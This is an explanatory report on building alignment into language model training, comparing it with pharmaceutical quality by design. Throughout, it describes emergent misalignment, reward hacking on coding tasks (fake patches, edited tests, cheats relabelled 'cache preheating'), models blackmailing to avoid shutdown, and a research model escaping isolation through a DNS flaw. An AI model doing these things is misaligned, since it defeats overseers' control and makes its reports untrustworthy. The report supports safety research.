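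In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed proposal. They call alignment, the work of making a model act on human values, "only an afterthought" in current training. They say nobody planned this. Early models were so weak that developers concentrated on making them more capable and added alignment on top once it became urgent. They compare this to the first nuclear reactors, where engineers used separate safety devices to keep inherent weaknesses in check. Disasters such as Chernobyl in 1986 then led engineers to look for reactors that were safe by design.

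Aydin and colleagues would put values into the pretraining text from the start. They suggest rewriting the text as the experiences of a single "I". For instance, a biography of a scientist who faked data would include this narrator's thoughts on how one lie had required more. Training would start with simple definitions of honesty and move on to difficult ethical dilemmas. Aydin and colleagues expect this to tie the model's values to its skills so closely that the two would be hard to separate.

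They report no experiments, and their plan relies on existing models to rewrite the text, because nothing else could rewrite that much of it. Yet the authors dismiss these models' values as "lipstick on a pig". They answer that such a model behaves well as long as nobody tries to subvert it. That addresses deliberate attacks, but a model that is subtly wrong in ordinary use could spread its faults throughout its successor's training text. The authors accept that early alignment may not be enough by itself and could serve as one more layer of protection, which is close to Wehrung's position.

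### Fitting a model into the drug makers' scheme

The table matches the steps of quality by design with their closest counterparts in language model training.

| Step | Tablet example | Closest counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the product | Works quickly, keeps for two years | A written specification of conduct, sometimes called a constitution |
| Choose critical attributes | 80% dissolves within 30 minutes | Scores on tests of conduct, such as how often the model admits that it doesn't know |
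| Find critical process settings | Granule moisture, pressing force | Training data, rewards, and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights |
| Map the design space | Combinations of moisture and force that give a good tablet | None |
| Control the process | Moisture sensor in the dryer | Monitoring during training, and tests of unfinished versions |
| Test the product | Dissolution test | Evaluations before release |

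The most basic difference between a language model and a batch of tablets is that every copy of the model has the same weights, and only the conversation varies. In this respect, a model is more like an aircraft type or an ordinary program. If one copy has a fault, they all do, so the defect is in the design. This makes testing easier in one way, because developers can test one copy instead of sampling many, but they can't fix a fault by discarding individual copies. When 0.1% of saline bags are contaminated, most patients get a clean bag whatever they do, but a rare fault in a model can affect anyone who types a prompt that triggers it. Copies of a model also make poor checks on each other, since even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

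A training run resembles a batch in drug manufacturing. Drug makers validate a process with three full-scale batches, so the developer of a leading model would have to pay for three enormous training runs to do the same.

### Writing the requirements

OpenAI's *Research and releases* describes the company's latest Model Spec as an account of intended behaviour built around core values and human oversight. Developers who turn such a document into measurable attributes have to make decisions that a chemist measuring dissolution doesn't face.

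The misalignment scores in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) depended on how the researchers defined misalignment. The team, who worked at OpenAI, trained the company's GPT-4o model on thousands of examples of insecure code or bad advice, then tested it with 44 questions on other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power. They classed satirical and absurd answers as incoherent. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave more of these answers, which may partly explain why they scored slightly lower for misalignment than models trained on subtly bad advice.

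Aydin and colleagues agree that codifying values is notoriously hard, but suggest that developers might not have to do it, because children can grow up decent without being able to recite any rules. That might work for training, but assurance still requires someone to define what counts as a failure so that testers have something to check the model against.

A list of requirements can also leave out a hazard, as it did with the impurity in valsartan. Wang and colleagues discovered that an internal version of GPT-4o, which had learned to answer every request and lacked the usual safety training, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not asked about it. Further training on harmless text written by people made this worse.

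### Why there is no design space

A drug company can define a design space because it has measured how its process settings jointly affect the tablet. Researchers have found some effects of this kind in language models, but no general rule that connects them.

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice examples were subtly wrong, but it took 75% with code. A limit on bad data based on the coding experiments would therefore be far too loose for health advice. The researchers also warn that 25% is not a safe limit, because other studies have changed a model's behaviour with much smaller shares.

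The effect of earlier safety training also varied. It made no meaningful difference when the team trained GPT-4o on written examples of bad answers. The team also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In that experiment, versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned than versions with it. Similarly, in the tablet example, pressing harder mattered much more when the granules were damp. Someone who had tried only written examples would have concluded that safety training offers no protection. Because the two experiments used different models, we can't tell whether the training method or the model made the difference.

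Each of these comparisons required separate training runs, and many settings might matter. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers. Before its discovery, a team listing what might make a model give malicious advice would have had little reason to include training on insecure code.

Developers can experiment on a smaller scale first, as drug companies do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The step from small scale to full scale is harder to justify for AI developers than for drug companies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as one reason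 it is hard to make AI safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. If larger runs produce new kinds of behaviour, small runs will be least informative about the models that most concern developers.

### An early warning from inside the model

In-process control carries over better to language models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes running evaluations throughout training and using the results to guide it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes monitoring training itself. These checks can help because bad behaviour may develop gradually. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the models became more misaligned as training went on, and some referred in their written reasoning to playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

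The same researchers found a signal that could appear even earlier. They examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Their method had four steps:

1. They recorded the activity of 2.1 million features while the model answered the test questions, before and after training on bad examples.
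2. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They artificially strengthened or weakened these features to see which ones changed the model's conduct, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
4. They looked at the texts that activated those ten, to work out what each one represented.

The most influential feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

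When just 5% of the training examples were bad, this feature was already substantially more active than before, but the behavioural tests found no misbehaviour. The models began to misbehave only at higher shares of bad data. A developer monitoring the feature could have checked the data before the behavioural tests showed any problem.

A score of zero leaves open whether those models were faulty. By the sampling formula, 44 answers without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 7%. Asking each question many times would give a tighter limit, but only for those 44 questions. The feature may have revealed a fault too rare for the tests to catch, or a shift that would never have affected users. Another result from the paper makes the alarm more credible. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored zero on the main tests, and the feature was more active in it too. Other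 tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Nobody has yet shown that the feature can be used to monitor a real training run. Wang and colleagues compared separate models after training had finished, rather than tracking one model as it trained. They also already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for. When they searched using only the training data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature still ranked in the top 100, but someone would have had to interpret those features to pick it out. The training was also brief, so the model's internal workings changed little, and the researchers think longer training might require different tools.

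Correcting the process may also be harder than measuring it. Lowering the force on a press does not affect the moisture sensor, but if developers trained a model to keep the toxic persona feature inactive, the model might learn to behave badly without activating it. Developers would avoid this problem if they used the signal only as a reason to stop and inspect the data.

### Standards for narrower systems

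Existing guidance on machine learning in safety-critical systems works around the lack of a design space by limiting what the system has to do. Conventional software assurance traces each requirement to particular lines of code, but nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, therefore asks for evidence about the data and the learning process, an approach it calls learning assurance.

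Suppose a company is building a camera system that recognises runways. The company first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as the distance to the runway, the weather and the light. It then has to show that its data represent all those conditions, keep the test data separate from the training data, and justify its claims about how well the system will perform on new images.

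The University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, produces a safety case for a machine learning component. It begins with the hazards of the complete system. For a driverless car, engineers might use the braking distance to calculate how far away the software must detect a pedestrian, and also work out how often it may miss one. They then build arguments about the data, the training and the tests, and check that the component still works in the car.

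Both methods depend on setting a measurable requirement and testing it thoroughly within known conditions, and neither predicts a model's behaviour from its learning rate or rewards. A general-purpose assistant doesn't operate within known conditions, because people can ask it almost anything. A company that used a language model for one restricted job, such as sorting insurance claims, could apply much more of this guidance.

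The two methods also largely leave out reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which value drift is the main concern. EASA's 2024 paper covers supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns without labels. It excludes reinforcement learning and systems that keep learning in service. York designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the system goes into use.

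### From research to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. OpenAI requires a review of both the model and its safeguards before each move between stages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The company had tightened its requirements after a cybersecurity test in July, when one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company.

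During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not believe that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind several barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break through them. Engineers prefer design measures like cutting the connection, which removes a route to harm whether or not the model behaves well. But isolation doesn't improve the model's values, and it works only if the barriers have no gaps.

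On 20 September, a model in training found one. It exploited a flaw in the setup of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. Its central control system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time it takes to decide to give that order.

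Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment. Before then, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model tends to act. OpenAI is still inspecting a trained model, but it does so before the model reaches the public.

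Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews the warnings its monitoring raised while staff used the model. This period of staff use is similar to flying a small fleet of aircraft for several months before adding more, although staff may use a model quite differently from the public.

OpenAI has also begun to work towards safety cases. In September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its first guidelines for them cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case assesses the risks of one system, whereas the safety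 frameworks that AI companies already had are policies for the whole organisation.

A safety case for a training run would be a step towards design-time assurance, because a developer would have to make the argument before the model was finished. It could also fail in the same way as the Nimrod's safety case, because a company that has already paid for a training run has a strong reason to conclude that it is safe to continue. OpenAI's reviews are largely internal. A safety advisory group within the company can check decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this process.

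These reviews begin before release partly because a model, unlike most half-made tablets, can do damage during development. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself", and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes making companies wait before their own staff can use a new model. The minimum wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. It could continue training in the meantime. The author considered blocking further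 training too, but decided this would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

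## Does good behaviour built in early survive later training?

Good behaviour that a model learns early can last through later training on unrelated subjects, but a small number of examples of the opposite behaviour can undo it. In one experiment, 164 examples were enough to make a model stop following rules it had learned from 190 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A gap in a model's knowledge is harder to reverse. When researchers kept a dangerous subject out of a model's pretraining text, the model resisted learning it through 300 million tokens of further training.

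### Leaving knowledge out

Anyone can download and retrain a model whose weights are public, so a safeguard in such a model has to survive retraining. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests. A few hundred steps of further training can remove them. Dangerous knowledge seems to stay in the model, and the safeguard only makes it harder to reach.

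In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of a hazardous area of biology out of models from the start. They pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search flagged documents on the subject and cleared the rest, more than 90% of the collection. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in, using about 0.83% as much computation as the training itself. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection.

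The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that relied on existing post-training safeguards. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly disabled the post-training safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one.

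O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, and that someone who can run a hundred can easily run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to get, because the collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests. Their models were small, had no training as assistants and mostly answered multiple-choice questions. A cleverer attack might also have worked.

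Filtering did not stop the models from answering well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might if a model could search the web. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but no defence held when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied passages.

Filtering also seems to work less well for behaviour than for facts. When other teams filtered out toxic and other harmful text, some of their models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for what they call propensities. They give toxicity, compliance with harmful requests, and following a set of principles as examples. A model can insult someone without the kind of specialised facts it needs to explain a laboratory technique. Value drift is a change in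 propensities, so developers who want to prevent it probably have to teach good conduct as well as filter out harmful text.

### Is it better to start early?

The engineering lesson suggests teaching good conduct as early as possible. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 1.7 billion weights, each pretrained on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. For some models, they also inserted a special tag into harmful text. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, 60% of the way through, or never. Until then, they trained each model only on text they had classed as safe.

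When the models generated text in the usual way, those that started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest at the end of it. The model that read only safe text throughout was the least safe, which fits the suspicion that filtering does little for propensities. Starting partway through also worked best after the models had learned to follow instructions. The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics, because even harmless training can make a model less safe, and starting at 20% worked best.

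Starting earliest worked best when the researchers used the tags to steer the output. To do this, the model works on ten possible continuations at once and repeatedly drops the half that seem most likely to lead to the "harmful" tag. Sam and colleagues suggest that the model needs long practice to link the tag reliably to harmful text. They think that without tags, a model may benefit from a basic grasp of language and the world before its safety training begins. They have not tested either explanation. The models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing. But if more data were always better, starting earliest should have worked best every time.

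Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the effect of training on text about AI. Much of what people write about AI describes it deceiving or overpowering them, and a model trained on this text might learn to act the same way. The researchers generated millions of documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, in which an AI has a tempting chance to misbehave and declines it. They added these to the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights, then gave all the models the same post-training.

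They measured misalignment with questions that had two possible answers. In one, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer.

| When the researchers added the documents | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
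|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| During midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| In a short extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Adding the documents at the very end worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, and used less than a tenth as much text. Developers can therefore try new documents on an existing model without repeating its pretraining. But adding them slightly earlier, during midtraining, gave a clearly worse result. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so this difference may be partly chance.

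The late documents also lost more of their effect. During post-training, misalignment rose by 14 percentage points in the model trained on them late and by four in the model trained on them throughout. These changes are approximate because the prompts used before and after post-training differed slightly. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to their post-training data, which mostly covered harmful user requests rather than an AI seeking power or deceiving people.

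The gains from the documents then lasted through another 728 million tokens of training on Python programming and multiple-choice questions, but they did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, the model whose earlier training data described well-behaved AI gave extreme answers on other subjects, just as the other models did.

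There are reasons to doubt that the documents gave the model good values in any deep sense. They described the same scenarios as many of the test questions, although the model did about as well on questions from a textbook kept out of the documents. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size tested for comparison, also scored 15.2%, so other training methods can reach the same level. Surprisingly, a model given documents about badly behaved AI throughout its early training finished at 26.9%, better than the model given no added documents. Perhaps the documents helped partly by making the subject familiar, however the AI in them behaved. But when the researchers added the bad examples late, the finished models got worse.

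### How 164 examples changed a model's choices

The tests in *Alignment Pretraining* did not include later training that directly opposed what the documents taught. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an experiment that did, in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages under a set of rules called the Charter, which never mentions price. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has any speciality the voyage needs and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages so far that year, with further rules to break ties.

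The rival motive is profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew. Suppose two crews qualify. One has made three voyages this year and asks for 900 coins, and the other has made seven and asks for 600. A clerk following the Charter would choose the first crew, and one seeking profit would choose the second. If the first crew had asked for only 500 coins, the clerk would choose it under either motive, and nobody could tell from the choice which motive the clerk had followed.

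The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, and had four steps:

1. The researchers midtrained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI clerks who follow the Charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. A comparison model read only ordinary text.
2. They taught both models to follow instructions in general.
3. They fine-tuned both models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. There were 8,192 of these, each showing a correct assignment. In the basic version, the Charter and profit always gave the same answer.
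4. They tested the models on new voyages where the two motives gave different answers.

The table shows how often each model chose the Charter's crew.

| Fine-tuning examples | Model that read about the Charter | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Both motives agree in all 8,192 | 90% | 37% |
| 164 favour profit, both agree in the rest | 13% | 5% |
| 164 favour the Charter, both agree in the rest | 92% | 77% |

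The documents worked well when the fine-tuning left the motive open. But when the researchers replaced just 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model mostly stopped following the Charter. These 164 examples contained at most about a thousandth as much text as the Charter documents. Adding more documents barely helped. Even after the model had trained on a billion tokens about the Charter, the share of its choices that followed the Charter fell from 89% to 17%. Fine-tuning also weakened the opposite motive, though less. A model that had read about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% after 164 examples that favoured the Charter.

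These 164 examples were more than a slight contamination, because they were the only ones that showed which motive the trainers wanted, and all of them pointed to profit. The researchers therefore also tried a balanced set, in which 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Training on this set also removed most of the documents' effect. In real training, a faulty grader could have a similar influence if it rewarded cheating in a small share of tasks and the other tasks gave no opportunity to cheat.

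Questioning the models did not reveal the change. The researchers compared two versions of the Charter model, one fine-tuned with the 164 profit examples and one without. They asked each version what the rules were, how it would choose a crew, and whether a business should keep to its fairness policy when another supplier is cheaper. Both versions stated the rules correctly and preferred rules to profit about equally often, so a developer who had only questioned them would have judged them equally trustworthy.

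### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers can't demonstrate good conduct in every situation, so they hope that documents will cover the rest. To test this, Baines and colleagues omitted two of the Charter's seven rules for choosing crews from the fine-tuning examples. This time every example followed the Charter, and both models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. In cases that depended on the two omitted rules, the model that had read about the Charter chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the model that had not. With Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, the figures were 37% and 26%.

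Even these gains depended partly on examples. Many of the documents described a clerk working through a particular case, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced the cases involving the two missing rules with general descriptions. The researchers also invented a version of Python with eight unusual rules and fine-tuned models on four of them. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the other four less often, although midtraining had included text about those rules.

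The training method also mattered. In tests on a newer Gemma model, the researchers replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments. The Charter documents then made a difference of only 8 percentage points when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. When it did write out its reasoning, it often considered the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

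These experiments mostly used one training run for each condition and an invented task much simpler than an assistant's real work. Baines and colleagues, who copied published methods, also expect that AI companies have better ones.

### When the effects last

AI companies' own results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model similar to o4-mini. One version was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

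On two-option questions like those in the original study, the version trained on documents about good AI still did best, but by a smaller margin. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same on most tests, and at least as well as the third version. In tasks where the model acted through software tools, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the model more familiar with the subject of misbehaviour, which could help it learn good conduct later.

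Anthropic had more success with documents about the constitution for its Claude models and stories about admirable AIs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment lasted through reinforcement learning.

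The content of the training material may explain some of the difference. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which an assistant passed up similar chances to misbehave, which reduced the model's misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the conversations also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

But Anthropic's reinforcement learning did not oppose the documents, since even models that had not been trained on them became better behaved during it. The fictional clerk's profit examples, by contrast, directly contradicted its documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models had identical fine-tuning but ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents, much as the ambiguous shipping examples led to different choices.

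Early teaching therefore seems to last best when later training supports it, leaves the question open or is unrelated to it. OpenAI's result fits this pattern less well, since training in mathematics and programming did not obviously contradict the documents. Developers who expect later training to reward bad conduct may need other measures, such as documents written to protect a model before it learns reward hacking.

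Good behaviour can also be taught later in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to teach beneficial traits. The improvements spread to subjects outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. A developer could use this kind of training after the stage most likely to cause harm, when less training remains to overwrite it.

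### Missing knowledge and instilled motives

These results suggest that withholding knowledge is a more durable protection than instilling a motive. A plausible reason is that restoring a missing subject requires teaching the model its facts, which may number in the thousands, while changing a motive only requires making the model favour one thing it can already do over another. The model that had read about the Charter could already compare prices, so the 164 examples didn't have to teach it a new skill.

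The shipping experiment provides the best evidence for the distinction. The same fine-tuning changed the model's choices but barely affected its knowledge of the Charter. The model had learned both from the same documents, so differences between models or training data can't explain why only the knowledge lasted.

If the distinction is right, withholding text should affect conduct less than knowledge. Tice and colleagues tested this by removing most discussion of AI from the training text. Before post-training, this reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 31%. After post-training, the rate was 30.8% for the filtered model and 34.9% for the unfiltered one. Good examples helped much more than filtering, and the model trained on them throughout had a rate of 13.2%.

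Other results show that the distinction has limits. The good conduct survived 728 million tokens of unrelated training, so it was hardly fragile. Missing knowledge stops protecting a model as soon as a user pastes the right passage into a prompt, which takes no retraining. The attacks also differed, because the researchers trying to restore the missing subject trained on general scientific text and then asked questions about the subject, while the 164 shipping examples showed the model exactly the choice it would face in the test. None of these studies made the fairer comparison, which would be to filter one subject out of a model's pretraining, teach the same model a rule, and count how many well-chosen examples it takes to reverse each.

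Even if withholding knowledge is more durable, developers can't use it against most kinds of value drift. A model that can write tests for a program knows enough to write fake ones, and its developers can't remove that knowledge without making it a worse programmer. They have to rely on its motives, which are easier for later training to change.

### Why a physical design is harder to overwrite

In a physical product, later work usually leaves early design choices in place. Once a maker has put saline in a bag that can withstand steam, labelling and packing the bag won't make it less resistant. Boeing could rewrite the 737 MAX's software after the crashes, but moving the engines would have meant redesigning much of the aircraft. Because early choices are expensive to reverse, mistakes in them are hard to fix, but good ones are also likely to last.

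Training offers much less of this protection, because later stages can directly change the same weights that store the earlier lessons. Ordinary software is also easy to change, but Android's Rust code stays memory-safe because the compiler checks each new version against the same rules. Developers have no comparable check that rejects a training step when it weakens a model's motives. They can retest the model after each stage, but the shipping experiment shows that they need to observe its behaviour in situations where its motives conflict.

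## Which measures prevent value drift while a model is being trained?

Developers can repair training tasks that reward cheating, change what a model learns from cheating, or limit how far training moves the model from where it started. Each approach has worked in some experiments. Repairing tasks has the best record so far, and in one experiment also produced a more capable model. Developers can only repair the flaws they find, though. The other measures don't depend on finding every flaw, but they are less reliable, and some slow useful learning.

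### Repairing the tasks

Safety engineers would rather remove a hazard than guard against it. In reinforcement learning, the obvious hazard to remove is a task that rewards a model for cheating, because reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment.

Coding tasks whose tests can be passed without fixing the bug are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of tasks in which a model has to fix a bug in real software. Rajan asked AI models for patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then ran each patch to confirm that it behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. One fake fix applied security settings only to the exact file names that appeared in the test.

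A task that a weak model can't exploit may therefore fail against a stronger one, including the same model later in its training. That is a good reason to repair tasks while training is under way, as Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, did at the Chinese company Tencent. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 256 programming tasks with known weaknesses, such as test files that the model could edit. Their method had five steps:

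1. The model attempts each task several times, and the grader scores the attempts as usual, even the cheats.
2. A detector examines and runs the code from successful attempts. It looks for signs of cheating, such as edited tests or a program that reads a stored answer file.
3. When the detector suspects a cheat, a larger model proposes a repair, such as locking the test files.
4. The repair takes effect only if it leaves the task itself unchanged, the cheat now fails and known good solutions still pass.
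5. The system tries the same repair on similar tasks.

Rewarding cheats in the first step gives the model no reason to hide them. In a comparison run, a monitor read everything the model wrote and cancelled the reward for suspected cheats. The model kept cheating but learned to describe copying stored answers as "cache preheating".

The table compares several of the runs. The new tasks still had their weaknesses, so a model could cheat on them.

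| Measure | Cheating during training | Cheating on new tasks | New tasks solved honestly within eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 30.5% | 79.4% | 22.5% |
| Penalty when a monitor reads signs of cheating | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty when running the code reveals cheating | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Repair throughout training | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |
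| Repair of a model that already cheats | 1.4% | 85.7% | 25.8% |

Before training, the model solved 24.2% of the new tasks. Training without any of the measures therefore taught it to cheat but made it no better at programming. With repairs, it could earn rewards only by solving the tasks, and the share it solved nearly doubled. The penalty based on running the code also prevented cheating, but it punished more than ten times as many valid solutions as cheats, and the model learned less.

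The timing of repairs also mattered. When Lu and colleagues started repairs on a model that had already learned to cheat, the model stopped cheating on the training tasks within two steps but still cheated in most of its attempts at new tasks. However, the model was small, and the researchers measured only cheating, not wider changes in its values.

Repairing tasks did not reduce the model's capability in this experiment, but it does take developers work. A repair can easily break a task. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to block cheats also rejected the correct fix, so developers need to run every new test against a correct solution. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports exploits in 22% of 1,860 tasks and notes that blocking one exploit can leave others open.

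Developers already do this work on a large scale. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers audited their tasks beforehand and still merged 305 fixes into 114 task repositories while it ran. One public task set had left the correct solution in a project's version history, where the model could look it up. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes developers who attacked their own tasks and found many ways to cheat that they had not seen during training. Some tasks will probably remain exploitable in any training run that uses thousands of them.

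### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting is meant for the flaws that remain. Normally, when a model cheats and earns a reward, the training algorithm makes cheating more likely. It may also strengthen related traits, such as a general readiness to deceive people. Under inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that makes cheating acceptable. A model that cheats is then doing what the developers asked, so learning to cheat need not make it more deceptive in general. The developers remove the instruction before releasing the model.

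In one instruction, researchers told the model, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity," and explained that this would help the developers understand their tasks better.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how strongly the first training step on insecure code pushed a model towards misaligned answers on other subjects. Adding an explanation that made the bad code unsurprising reduced this push. A scrambled version reduced it only about a tenth as much, so the meaning mattered, not just the extra text. Nadaf did not check whether the benefit lasted to the end of training.

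Inoculation doesn't stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time with the inoculation instruction and almost never without it. The cheating had become tied to the prompt, so a similar prompt could trigger it later. Inoculation also doesn't make an exploitable task useful, since a model that cheats on a programming task gets little practice at programming.

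### Four versions of one training run

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) compared inoculation with repaired tasks and with documents that the model read beforehand. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, and 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending its program before the tests ran or by returning stored copies of the expected answers, and the prompt described both tricks.

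In the version with documents, the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 invented articles and other texts (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The inoculation prompt had much the same message. If this training had worked, developers could have used it to protect a model against later training that they didn't control.

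The researchers then tested each model for misalignment. In one test, the model could blackmail someone to prevent the use of a new monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. A second AI model held conversations with each model to provoke bad behaviour, and these conversations produced eight more ratings. The average of all ten scores runs from 0 to 1, where higher is worse.

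| Version | Did the model learn to cheat? | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| Repaired tasks | No | Lower than with no measure |
| Inoculation prompt | Yes | About as low as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Documents beforehand | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

After the documents were introduced, the model expressed approval of reward hacking more often than the original model did, even after another model had argued against it for several turns, and it judged its own cheating more favourably. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that had no protection. The two groups of runs did not overlap, and Jose and Stastny calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

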